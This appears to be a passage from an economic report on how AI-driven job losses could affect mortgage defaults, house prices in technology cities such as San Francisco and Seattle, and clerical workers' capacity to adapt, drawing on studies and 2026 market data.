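Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, estimated how common each type was among underwater borrowers in 2008–2015:

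| Reason for default | Share of underwater defaults |
|---|---|
| A loss of income or similar event alone | 70% |
| Both the event and negative equity | 24% |
| Negative equity alone | 6% |

Earlier studies estimated that 30–70% of mortgage defaults were caused by negative equity alone, meaning that borrowers chose not to pay because they owed more than their homes were worth. These studies often relied on regional unemployment or other rough measures of hardship, so they could mistake someone who had lost her job for someone who had chosen not to pay. Ganong and Noel instead linked mortgage records to bank accounts. They used defaulters who still had positive equity as a benchmark, since negative equity could not have caused those defaults.

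In the year before default, monthly income in the benchmark group fell by an amount equal to 92.8% of the mortgage payment. Among underwater defaulters it fell by 87.1%, and among all underwater borrowers, most of whom kept paying, by 0.9%. The share of underwater defaults that required some event such as a job loss is therefore

(87.1 − 0.9) ÷ (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%.

The remaining 6% of defaults were strategic. The events behind the other 94% include illness and divorce as well as job loss, so job loss accounts for less than 94%. But *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, an earlier paper on the same question, estimates that losing a job raises the likelihood of default as much as a 35% fall in home equity does.

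Some people with positive equity default even though they could sell, because home equity is slow to turn into cash, especially for someone without an income. Six months before default, the borrowers in Ganong and Noel's data had average bank balances of $1,500–$1,800, little more than one mortgage payment.

Walking away from the mortgage is also less attractive because the household then has to pay rent. *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?* (Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues, 2025) found that realistic rents and mild penalties for default were enough to eliminate purely strategic default in its model. These findings should apply reasonably well to job loss from automation, since a household that loses its pay has the same bills whatever the cause.

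### How the loss reaches neighbours and lenders

Houses sold after foreclosure fetch about 27% less than similar houses, according to a study of 1.8 million sales in Massachusetts (Campbell, Giglio and Pathak, *Forced Sales and House Prices*, 2011). Sellers in a hurry cannot wait for the buyer who would pay most, but this probably doesn't explain the whole discount, because the discounts after an owner's death (5–7%) or bankruptcy (3%) are much smaller, as HousingWire reports. Neglect may also lower the price, since an owner who expects to lose her house has little reason to repair it, and an empty house can deteriorate further.

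Campbell and colleagues also estimate that a foreclosure lowers the price of a house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) away by around 1%. If 20 houses worth $200,000 each stood at that distance, their owners would lose a total of $40,000. Prices may fall because the foreclosed house makes the street less attractive, or because it adds to the houses for sale when few people are buying.

Falling prices can then cause further defaults, but Ganong and Noel's results suggest that this effect is limited. Among borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth, removing the negative equity would have prevented only 30% of defaults, while preventing income loss and similar events would have prevented 94%. A wave of layoffs would therefore cause many defaults even if house prices held steady.

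Prices matter more for how much the lender loses on each default. Suppose the lender forecloses on the $180,000 house in the invented town and sells it at a 27% discount, for about $131,000. The lender gets all its money back if the borrower owed $100,000, but loses about $59,000 plus legal costs if she owed $190,000. Job loss becomes a serious problem for lenders when many borrowers cannot pay and have little equity, especially for a bank that makes most of its loans in one town.

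American mortgage holders had $17.5 trillion of home equity in late 2026, and the average holder could have borrowed another $204,000 against the home and still kept a fifth of its value as equity, according to McBride (2026), in *November ICE Mortgage Monitor*. Most could therefore repay their loans by selling, if they found a buyer in time. Recent buyers with small deposits were in a weaker position, since prices had risen only 1.0% in a year. Negative equity was already a concern in Florida and Texas.

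### How quickly the damage appears

Homeowners can start missing mortgage payments within months of a layoff. In Ganong and Noel's data, income dropped sharply in the months before default, which they defined as three missed payments. The professional with a large mortgage in the savings example would run out of money after 4.4 months. If she then stopped paying, she would reach three missed payments in the seventh month. Other households might keep paying until their unemployment benefits ended after six months, so a winter layoff could lead to default in the autumn.

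It is less clear how soon prices fall, because Glaeser and Gyourko's study and Notowidigdo's both compared censuses ten years apart. Their results do show that cities can keep losing population for decades. Of the 39 large American cities that lost population in the 1950s, 33 shrank again in the 1960s and 37 in the 1970s.

Spreading the same loss over ten years would give the housing stock time to shrink. In the invented town, suppose 50 houses a year wear out and nobody replaces them while prices are below the cost of building. The table compares losing demand from 1,000 households at once with losing it from 100 households a year:

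| Time since the decline began | House price after a sudden loss | House price after a ten-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 years | $185,000 | $195,000 |
| 10 years | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| 20 years | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Both paths end at the same price after ten years, but the slower one never falls below $190,000. It also gives owners time to pay down their loans. Someone who borrowed $190,000 over 30 years at 7% would owe about $163,000 after a decade, so she would have $27,000 of equity when prices reached their lowest point. After a sudden loss, she would immediately owe $10,000 more than her home was worth, and she would be trying to sell alongside many other people who had just lost their jobs.

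Buyers who expect a slow decline may offer less from the start, so some of the fall in house prices would happen sooner. A gradual decline also does not protect people who buy partway through it with a small deposit.

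## Are expensive technology cities better or worse placed?

A software engineer who loses her job in San Francisco or Seattle has more possible employers nearby than she would almost anywhere else. She also has higher bills, and many of her neighbours have the same skills. Big technology cities are therefore good places to lose a job when one employer is cutting staff, but their advantage shrinks when most of the industry is cutting at once.

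### How a large labour market helps

*Size Matters* (Moretti and Yi, 2024) found that US workers whose firms had closed spent less time out of work and lost less pay if they were in larger labour markets. They were also less likely to have to move away, and their new jobs lasted longer. The study used employment records and treated each industry in each commuting zone as a separate labour market, so it could compare people from large and small industries in the same area. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect abler people choosing to live in big cities.

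Graduates who lost their jobs were somewhat more likely to be working again within a year if they were in a larger job market. A market 1% larger raised their chance by 0.023 percentage points, which implies a rise of about 5 points in a market ten times as large. The effect was stronger in industries with specialised skills.

Bleakley and Lin (2012) found that workers in densely populated areas change occupation and industry less often, including after losing a job. In Washington State, losing a good match between worker and employer accounted for the largest part of the long-run fall in displaced workers' hourly pay. A specialist is more likely to find a second good match where many firms use her speciality.

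A large technology city's advantage depends on other firms still hiring. Suppose one city has 50,000 software jobs and another has 1,000, and 1% of the jobs in each fall vacant every month. If a single firm with 100 engineers closes, the large city has 500 vacancies for them in the first month. The small city has ten, so placing everyone would take ten months. But if every software employer cuts 5% of its staff, 2,500 people compete for 500 monthly vacancies in the large city and 50 compete for ten in the small one. Placing everyone would then take five months in either city, and the large city's only remaining advantage would be that its wider choice of jobs makes a good match more likely.

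### The same savings in different cities

High housing costs use up savings faster. Take an engineer who earned $220,000, has $40,000 in liquid savings and spends $4,000 a month on everything except housing. To isolate the effect of housing, assume she receives $1,950 a month in unemployment benefit for six months wherever she lives.

The typical asking rent in San Francisco was $4,820 in October 2026 (Carbonaro, *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*, 2026). For owners, the example uses median July sale prices of $1.6 million in San Francisco and $809,479 in Seattle, from the technology news site GeekWire. For the cheaper place, it uses the national median of $384,613, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Home Prices Fall 0.7% as Buyers Gain Bargaining Power* (2026). Each owner has just bought with a 20% deposit and a 30-year mortgage at 7.21%.

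| | Monthly housing cost | Monthly shortfall with benefits | How long savings last |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, owner | $8,700 | $10,750 | 3.7 months |
| San Francisco, renter | $4,820 | $6,870 | 5.8 months |
| Seattle, owner | $4,400 | $6,450 | 6.2 months |
| Cheaper place, owner | $2,090 | $4,140 | 8.5 months |

These figures leave out property tax, insurance and repairs, so the owners' savings would run out somewhat sooner. Few people could buy a median-priced San Francisco home on this salary alone, since mortgage payments would take 47% of pre-tax pay.

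The San Francisco renter has to find work about a third faster than the owner in the cheaper place to avoid running out of money. A large labour market probably doesn't speed up her search that much. If 80% of engineers in a small market found work within a year, at a steady rate, raising that share to 85% would shorten the average search by only about a sixth. But technology cities usually pay more, so she may have saved more before the layoff.

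Washington's benefits for high earners are more generous than California's. With benefits of $1,000 a week, the Seattle owner's savings would last 7.9 months, almost as long as in the cheaper place.

Long-standing owners in expensive cities, unlike renters, can also sell their homes and use the proceeds to move somewhere cheaper. Someone who owes $400,000 on a median-priced Seattle home could sell it, pay 6% in selling costs and keep about $361,000, nearly enough to buy a home at the national median price without a mortgage. But if local prices fell by 10% because many others were selling too, the owner would keep about $76,000 less.

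### When pay and savings depend on the same industry

Technology companies often pay part of an employee's salary in shares. Shares in Meta, the owner of Facebook, fell by 24.1% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, according to Carbonaro. If the San Francisco renter had kept her $40,000 in Meta shares, she would have had about $30,400 left, enough to last 4.4 months instead of 5.8. Employees who leave also usually forfeit any shares they have been promised but do not yet own.

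Shares protect workers better against automation that succeeds than against a slump in the industry. If a company replaces engineers with software and becomes more profitable, a former engineer who kept her shares receives some of the gain. If investors lose faith in the whole industry, an engineer may lose her job and much of her savings in the same month.

Housing demand in San Francisco depends heavily on the value of two AI companies' shares. In July 2026, before either company had gone public, Redfin (2026), a property brokerage, estimated that current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could together buy 29% of all homes in the metropolitan area with the proceeds from selling their shares. The estimate measures their wealth and overstates what they would buy, since few of them would spend all of it on housing.

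A boom can also hurt people who lose their jobs during it. In a declining town, falling rents make up for part of the fall in pay. In San Francisco, where about six in ten occupied homes are rented, the typical asking rent rose by about 26% in the year to October 2026. A displaced engineer whose old skills are losing value would be competing for a flat there with people whose skills are worth more than ever. One technology worker described in Fortune (2026) stayed in their flat because they could not afford to move, even though their rent had risen by 9.9%.

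### The 2001 technology bust

The San Francisco Bay Area has lost technology jobs suddenly before. After internet companies' share prices collapsed in 2000, the San Jose area, which includes most of Silicon Valley, lost roughly a fifth of its jobs by 2004. Federal payroll figures show that employment there did not return to its earlier peak until about 2015, partly because of the Great Recession of 2007–2009. More people moved away to other parts of the United States than moved in from them, but births and immigration kept the population roughly level.

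House prices held up despite the job losses. The S&P Case-Shiller index for the San Francisco area dipped in 2001, began rising again in 2002, and by 2006 was more than 50% above its 2001 peak. Rents fell steeply, so tenants who stayed got some relief, while most owners kept the wealth in their homes.

Cheaper borrowing explains much of this. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage fell from about 7% at the start of 2001 to just over 5% in mid-2003, which let a buyer borrow about 20% more for the same monthly payment. The area had also built few homes during the boom, so it had little surplus housing when workers left. Looser lending pushed prices up further in the following years.

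Owners could not count on the same help in 2026. The average mortgage rate was 7.28% in the week ending November 19, up from 6.26% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *Map shows where home sales are falling the most across US*), so a buyer could borrow about 10% less for the same monthly payment.

The dot-com bust is also an uncertain guide to job loss from AI. Demand for programmers came back because the internet kept growing and people still had to write its software. If AI takes over much of that work, technology companies could recover, or never decline, without rehiring the people they dismissed. The wealth of the companies' owners and remaining staff might then keep house prices high, while the dismissed workers have to leave the area.

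### Seattle and San Francisco in 2026

Seattle and San Francisco housing moved in opposite directions in 2026. In July, according to the Redfin figures in GeekWire, the two areas compared with a year earlier as follows:

| | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Median sale price | +6.0% | −3.6% |
| Homes sold | +8.5% | −9.1% |
| Homes listed for sale | −18.4% | +16.7% |

Redfin attributes much of the difference to AI. New AI wealth was raising demand in San Francisco. Inman (2026), a property news site, lists layoffs in Seattle at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Expedia over the previous year. Layoffs can reduce housing demand by far more than the loss of the dismissed workers as buyers, because colleagues who still have jobs put off buying. Layoffs also discourage people from moving to the city. In Redfin's data, the net inflow of house-hunters from the Bay Area to Seattle was only 369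 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 5,166 five years earlier.

The timing of pending sales is the best evidence for separating the effect of layoffs from that of mortgage rates. A sale is pending when the seller has accepted an offer but the sale has not gone through. *Tech layoffs hit Seattle housing market as pending sales post sharpest drop* (Schlosser, 2026) reports the July figure for Seattle, and *Pending home sales sink to record low, Redfin data shows* (Once, 2026) reports the October figures.

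| Pending sales compared with a year earlier | Seattle area | United States | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | −15.6% | +2% | 18 |
| Four weeks to October 18 | −28.8% | −14.4% | 14 |
| Four weeks to November 29 | −30.5% | −14.7% | 16 |

Mortgage rates cannot easily explain the July gap. Tucker (2026), in *Numbers to Know 10/12/26*, part of a series of market updates from the brokerage Windermere, notes that rates rose above their year-earlier level only in mid-August. Seattle was already doing much worse than the country by then. From August, rates climbed quickly and sales fell nationwide. Seattle's sales also fell further, but its gap with the rest of the country did not widen, so most of the decline after July looks like the effect of interest rates rather than new layoffs.

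Layoffs probably explain only some of the remaining gap of about 15 points. In late November pending sales were also down 27.3% in Las Vegas, which is not a technology centre, and 25.7% in Portland, Oregon. Washington State had raised taxes on its highest earners, which may have reduced demand for expensive homes around Seattle. Buyers in expensive cities also borrow more, so the same rise in interest rates adds more dollars to their monthly payments.

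The size of the fall varies by source. Tucker puts the July drop in pending sales at 11% in King County, which contains Seattle, and attributes part of it to the month having one fewer Tuesday than the year before. The table's national July figure also comes from his updates, not from Redfin. For October, KIRO 7's *Home listings jump more than 25%* (2026) reports a fall of nearly 18% across the area covered by the Northwest Multiple Listing Service, which is much wider than Seattle.

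Seattle's house prices have fallen much less than its sales. In August the median price in King County was 7% lower than a year earlier, according to Tucker, and the October median for the wider listing area was down 3.1%. Prices in Washington State had been flat for years before the latest layoffs. The Washington Center for Real Estate Research's *Washington Housing Market Report Q2 2026* (2026) attributes this to the jump in mortgage rates in 2022, which discouraged buyers from buying and owners with cheap loans from selling.

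Share prices matter more in the Bay Area. Sales of luxury homes in the San Francisco area rose by 39.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 15.1% for mid-priced homes, according to ABC News' *AI boom heats up Bay Area housing market* (2026). Many of the buyers sold shares to pay in cash or make a large deposit, so higher mortgage rates hardly affected them, but a fall in technology shares would. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 18% between October 6 and November 20.

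The fall in share prices had not produced an obvious drop in Bay Area home sales by the end of November. In San Jose, pending sales were 2.2% higher than a year earlier, while they were falling almost everywhere else. It may be too soon to see an effect, because buyers can take months to arrange a purchase and many still had large gains from earlier years. Seattle's slump began well before the sell-off, so falling shares cannot have started it.

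The evidence linking AI wealth to San Francisco home prices is plausible but circumstantial. Luxury home prices in the Bay Area rose by 13.4% in the two years after the launch of ChatGPT, more than twice as much as prices in the next tier, and Redfin found no similar surge in other expensive coastal markets. Redfin describes its analysis as "not causal". The boom may also be concentrated in the city itself. Zillow, a property website, put the typical home value in the city up 17.2% in the year to October, but the Case-Shiller index for the wider metropolitan area rose by only 3.7% in the year to September.

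Seattle and San Francisco are both large technology labour markets with expensive housing, yet layoffs left one with a glut of unsold homes while the other boomed. How a technology city does depends more on whether new local firms are growing as older ones cut staff, and whether those firms would hire the laid-off workers, than on the city's size.

### Could layoffs cause a white-collar mortgage crisis?

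In the more alarming scenarios, many well-paid workers lose their jobs to AI and default on large mortgages, forced sales push home prices down, and lenders take heavy losses. No such crisis had happened by early December 2026. On December 3, Redfin (2026) reported that national sale prices had dipped for a fourth consecutive week, but they were only 0.7% lower than a year earlier.

The first step in the scenario is credible. Ganong and Noel found that a loss of income or a similar event contributes to nearly all defaults, and the San Francisco owner in the example would run out of money in under four months.

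The later steps need much bigger shocks than those of 2026. A Seattle buyer who put down a 20% deposit could sell her home, cover the selling costs and still repay her mortgage unless prices had fallen by more than about 15%. Owners who bought years ago could withstand much larger falls.

AI wealth makes some expensive neighbourhoods less vulnerable to default. Veronica Peter, an estate agent quoted by Carbonaro, says most buyers competing for San Francisco's luxury homes make all-cash offers. These owners could lose a lot of money if AI shares crashed, but they have no mortgage to default on. Peter expects a bust to affect luxury markets most and to spread somewhat to other areas. Jake Krimmel, an economist at the property website Realtor.com, says shares and house prices usually fall together only when something else, such as a recession or rising unemployment, affects both.

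The AI layoff and AI crash scenarios also rest on opposite assumptions. Mass layoffs are most likely if AI works well enough to replace people, which should raise many technology firms' profits, while a crash is most likely if AI disappoints investors. A city could suffer both if firms automated to save money during a slump, but adding the two worst cases together would exaggerate the danger.

A lack of mortgage defaults in late 2026 would be only slightly reassuring, because a Seattle homeowner laid off in July might not default until the following spring.

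### Where forecasts expect the most harm

An index from Tufts University puts technology regions among the places where AI threatens the most work. This makes sense if risk means exposure, since people there do a lot of writing, analysis and programming, and local employers tend to adopt new tools early. But exposure doesn't measure how quickly people could find other work.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, forecast the effects of AI agents in the San Francisco Bay Area, Seattle, Austin, Boston and New York up to 2030. These agents can carry out a whole piece of work without a person handling the steps in between. Gupta and Kumar score each occupation by multiplying four numbers for each of its tasks and adding up the results. The four numbers are the task's importance, how well AI can do it, how much of it an agent could do without handing over to a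 person, and how far AI has spread in the region. They forecast that 93.2% of the 236 occupations they study will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2030.

The differences between cities come entirely from the adoption curves that Gupta and Kumar chose. In a given year, they use the same adoption figure for every task in a region. For 2030, that figure is 0.91 in the Bay Area, 0.81 in Seattle and 0.69 in New York, so every occupation scores about 12% higher in the Bay Area than in Seattle. An occupation that scores 0.38 in the Bay Area would score 0.34 in Seattle, just below the moderate-risk threshold of 0.35, even if the work were identical.

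The forecast is also a limited guide to technology cities because it covers finance, law, health care, sales and office work but leaves out computing occupations. It therefore does not estimate the risk to the software engineers whose pay supports much of the local housing market. Judges have some of the highest scores, although a court is unlikely to replace them just because AI can do much of their reading and drafting.

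Manning and Aguirre draw a different map because they also consider workers' savings and their chances of finding other work. On those measures, many people in technology cities are better prepared for job loss than their exposure to automation suggests. A city's average can obscure exceptions, such as a recent home buyer with a large mortgage or an office clerk who pays San Francisco rent without an engineer's salary.

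## Is AI displacing workers suddenly, and who is least able to adjust?

By December 2026 AI had not caused a wave of layoffs large enough to show up in national US figures. Employers were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to AI. If sudden layoffs come, secretaries and office clerks may find it hardest to cope, because they tend to have modest savings and skills that suit few other jobs.

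### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Roughly 200,000 Americans a month lost their jobs through displacement in 2023–25, so AI would account for only about one in 40 of those losses.

The true number could be higher, because Goldman counted only companies that announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. That leaves out companies that automate quietly or let a team shrink as people leave. The number could also be lower, since executives may blame AI for cuts that correct earlier over-hiring. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from a Stanford research institute, suggests that other companies are cutting staff to free up money for AI investment. Those workers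 still lose their jobs, but they may be able to do the same work elsewhere because AI has not taken over their tasks.

Employers' stated reasons also change too quickly to be a good measure of what AI can do. In May 2026 they cited AI for 38,579 job cuts, about 40% of the month's total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. In October they cited it for 1,265, a drop of 97%. That drop is more likely to reflect a few large companies' announcements in the spring, or a change in how executives explained their decisions, than a decline in AI's ability to replace people.

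Comparing displaced workers' outcomes avoids relying on what employers say. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman found people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 were about 10 percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to be unemployed a year later. Those under 35 returned to full-time work sooner than older people, but took about three weeks longer than other displaced workers. Like Goldman's historical research, this comparison relies on people's occupations, so a general slump in office hiring could have produced the same result.

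Unemployment figures show little sign so far that AI is displacing workers. Between 2022 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed, according to SIEPR. Such figures usually classify people by their last job, so they leave out graduates who have never had a job.

### Hiring that did not happen

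The shortfall in white-collar jobs is much larger than the number of layoffs. In a November 2026 report written with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to set up, the Burning Glass Institute estimates the shortfall at 1.5 million. This is the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the level it would have reached if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

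The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, and many people who would otherwise have worked in offices probably have some of them, so the gap does not mean 1.5 million people are unemployed. The researchers also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 0.6% a year, which is too slow to be sudden displacement. About one in ten bank tellers leaves the occupation each year. If other office workers leave at a roughly similar rate, employers could make cuts several times as large without laying anyone off.

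Young workers have borne much of the change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare people of the same age in different occupations. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

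The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed occupations with employment in the less exposed ones, so it is not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment rose from 100 to 105 in the less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 85 in the exposed ones. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

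There are good reasons to think AI is partly responsible. The losses are mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks better. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also found that employment fell among young people in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, which AI can reproduce, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice.

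But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. They describe their results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. According to SIEPR, two studies also found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT launched that November. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other influences, the fall in young people's employment was not noticeable until 2024. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the first part of the decline, but a more plausible one for the rest.

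*Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the French central bank, found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

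Total employment can hold steady while hiring falls because fewer people are leaving. Suppose a firm with 100 staff used to hire 25 people a year and lose 25. If it now hires 18 and loses 18, it still has 100 staff but hires seven fewer people each year. This makes AI's role less certain, since a firm may hire less simply because it has fewer vacancies to fill.

Studies of American graduates seem to disagree about AI's effect on employment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13% among the graduates most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people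 without degrees. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that unemployment among 2026 graduates could be the highest in years.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop earns less without being unemployed, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying industries. A national survey could also miss a modest rise in unemployment among the small group of graduates most exposed.

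As with attrition, most of the cost of reduced hiring falls on people entering the workforce. A graduate who would have started on $50,000 but starts on 13% less loses $6,500 in her first year. She gets no severance and usually no unemployment benefit. The larger danger is that she never gets the experience that would have made her hard to replace. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed across the wider economy.

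The shortage of vacancies could also explain part of the extra time that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs spend looking for work.

### Who could cope with losing a job

Many of the Americans most exposed to AI are also relatively well placed to find other work. Manning and Aguirre reached this conclusion by giving 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the workforce, a score for adaptive capacity. This means how well the people in an occupation could get through a job loss. The score gives equal weight to four things:

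| Component | How Manning and Aguirre measure it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid wealth | The occupation's median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt | Raises it |
| Skill transferability | How closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs, with more weight on large and growing occupations | Raises it |
| Density | Workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | Raises it |
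| Age | The share of workers aged 55 or over | Lowers it |

*Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that about 37.1 million people work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, including software developers, financial managers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 86% of them are women.

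Three large clerical occupations account for more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. The table compares them with two occupations that are about as exposed but have much higher scores:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
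| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

The vulnerable jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country. They make up 3.9% of employment in the average metropolitan or smaller urban area, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten areas. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, are in places where universities or state governments employ many clerks. These include college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. San Jose (2.9%) and Seattle (3.1%) are below average, though large cities have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers.

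Brookings suggests that this even spread may be encouraging, because displaced clerks might still find plenty of other work locally. That seems right if the losses come slowly. But if half of these jobs disappeared within a year, an average area would lose about 2% of its employment. That is about as much as in the average German mass layoff described earlier, and hundreds of areas would be hit at once.

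### Working out the score for secretaries

Secretaries' exposure of 59% is roughly the share of their tasks that a chatbot-style AI model could greatly speed up, with tasks that would also need extra software counted as half. For example, a job's exposure would be 60% if a model could greatly speed up four of its ten tasks on its own and another four with extra software. Secretaries are well within the most exposed quarter of jobs, which starts at 46%.

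To calculate adaptive capacity, Manning and Aguirre first put the four components on a common scale, on which zero is the average for all workers and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The component values below are invented, but they show how secretaries could end up with their actual score of 14:

| Component | Compared with the average | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid wealth | 0.6 below | −0.6 |
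| Skill transferability | 0.4 below | −0.4 |
| Density | 0.1 below | −0.1 |
| Share aged 55 or over | 0.7 above | −0.7 |
| Average | | −0.45 |

The last step ranks occupations by their averages. If 14% of workers are in occupations with an average below the secretaries' −0.45, secretaries score 14. Because that score is under 25, all 1.7 million secretaries count towards the 6.1 million.

In this example, age lowers secretaries' average the most. If they were no older than other workers, their average would rise to −0.275 and they would move up the ranking without having more money or better skills.

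### Where the score can mislead

An occupation's score reveals little about any one worker in it. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Both get the same high score. In the German plant closures, occupation and other recorded characteristics explained little of the variation in workers' losses. A government could use the scores to help decide where to offer support, but they would be a poor way to decide which workers qualify.

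The size of the vulnerable group also depends on the cut-off. Receptionists score 30 and translators 29, just outside the group. Including every highly exposed occupation that scores 30 or less would add about 1.3 million people. Manning and Aguirre tried other ways of building the index and still found that the vulnerable workers were mostly clerical, but the scores of individual occupations depend more on the method.

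The index may also make young workers look safer than they are, since having fewer people over 55 always raises an occupation's score. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that job loss costs the youngest and oldest workers more than those in between, so they tested versions that also count workers under 25. The Goldman data partly support the main version, since younger people displaced from exposed jobs found work sooner. But the index covers only people who already have an occupation, so it leaves out graduates who have not been hired.

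The scores are least reliable for sudden displacement. They rely mostly on studies of local job losses that left related occupations intact, and Manning and colleagues say the index may be most useful when a job loss is fairly isolated. The earlier examples showed that savings and dense labour markets help less when many similar workers are looking for jobs at once.

Transferable skills have a similar weakness. Suppose a secretary could move into either of two equally large occupations. Her skills are an 80% match for one that official projections expect to grow by 10% over a decade, and a 90% match for one they expect to shrink by 10%. Her transferability would be

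(0.8 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (1.1 + 0.9) = 0.845,

which is almost the same as the simple average of 0.85. Similar jobs therefore count nearly in full even when they are disappearing. If the shrinking occupation were general office work, AI could close off both her old job and her closest alternative. Clerical workers may be in a worse position than their already low scores suggest.

These are all estimates of what would happen if clerical workers lost their jobs, and many may keep them. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations have high potential exposure to AI, but workers in them use it little so far. Goldman already sees AI reducing employment, but in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology occupations.

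### Is a sudden wave coming?

The most alarming well-known forecast is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). He has also said that AI could push unemployment to 20%, which would mean 34 million unemployed people in an American labour force of 170 million.

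People who expect a sudden wave of job losses argue that businesses are adopting AI unusually fast and that it can do cognitive work across many occupations. Displaced clerks might then have few other office jobs to move into.

The data on young workers provide a rough check on Amodei's forecast. Their employment gap widened by four percentage points in the year to mid-2026. At that pace it would be about 35% by mid-2030, and it would have to widen about twice as fast to reach the half he forecasts. That could happen, since AI is improving quickly, but the trend so far doesn't imply it. The gap also isn't quite the same as the share of jobs lost, because it compares exposed occupations with others.

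Brynjolfsson himself considers an AI "job apocalypse" unlikely, although he expects AI to affect entry-level work, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Sceptics also point out that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic gains did not appear until the late 1990s, because businesses first had to buy software, retrain staff and reorganise. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. Brookings finds that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT's release as it did in the early years of commercial computers and the internet.

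This evidence is reassuring about the recent past but much less useful for predicting the next few years, because it mostly reflects the first firms to use AI and the weaker systems they had. By late 2026, 25% of US workplaces were using AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier.

In other forecasts, large losses occur over a longer period. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending partly on how quickly firms automate. The report projects that the economy will create more jobs than it loses, but that only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

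Goldman's forecast is similar in size. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, assuming it eventually raises productivity by 15%. He had earlier put that share at about 15 million people over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 1.5 million people a year, on top of the roughly 2.5 million displaced annually in 2023–25.

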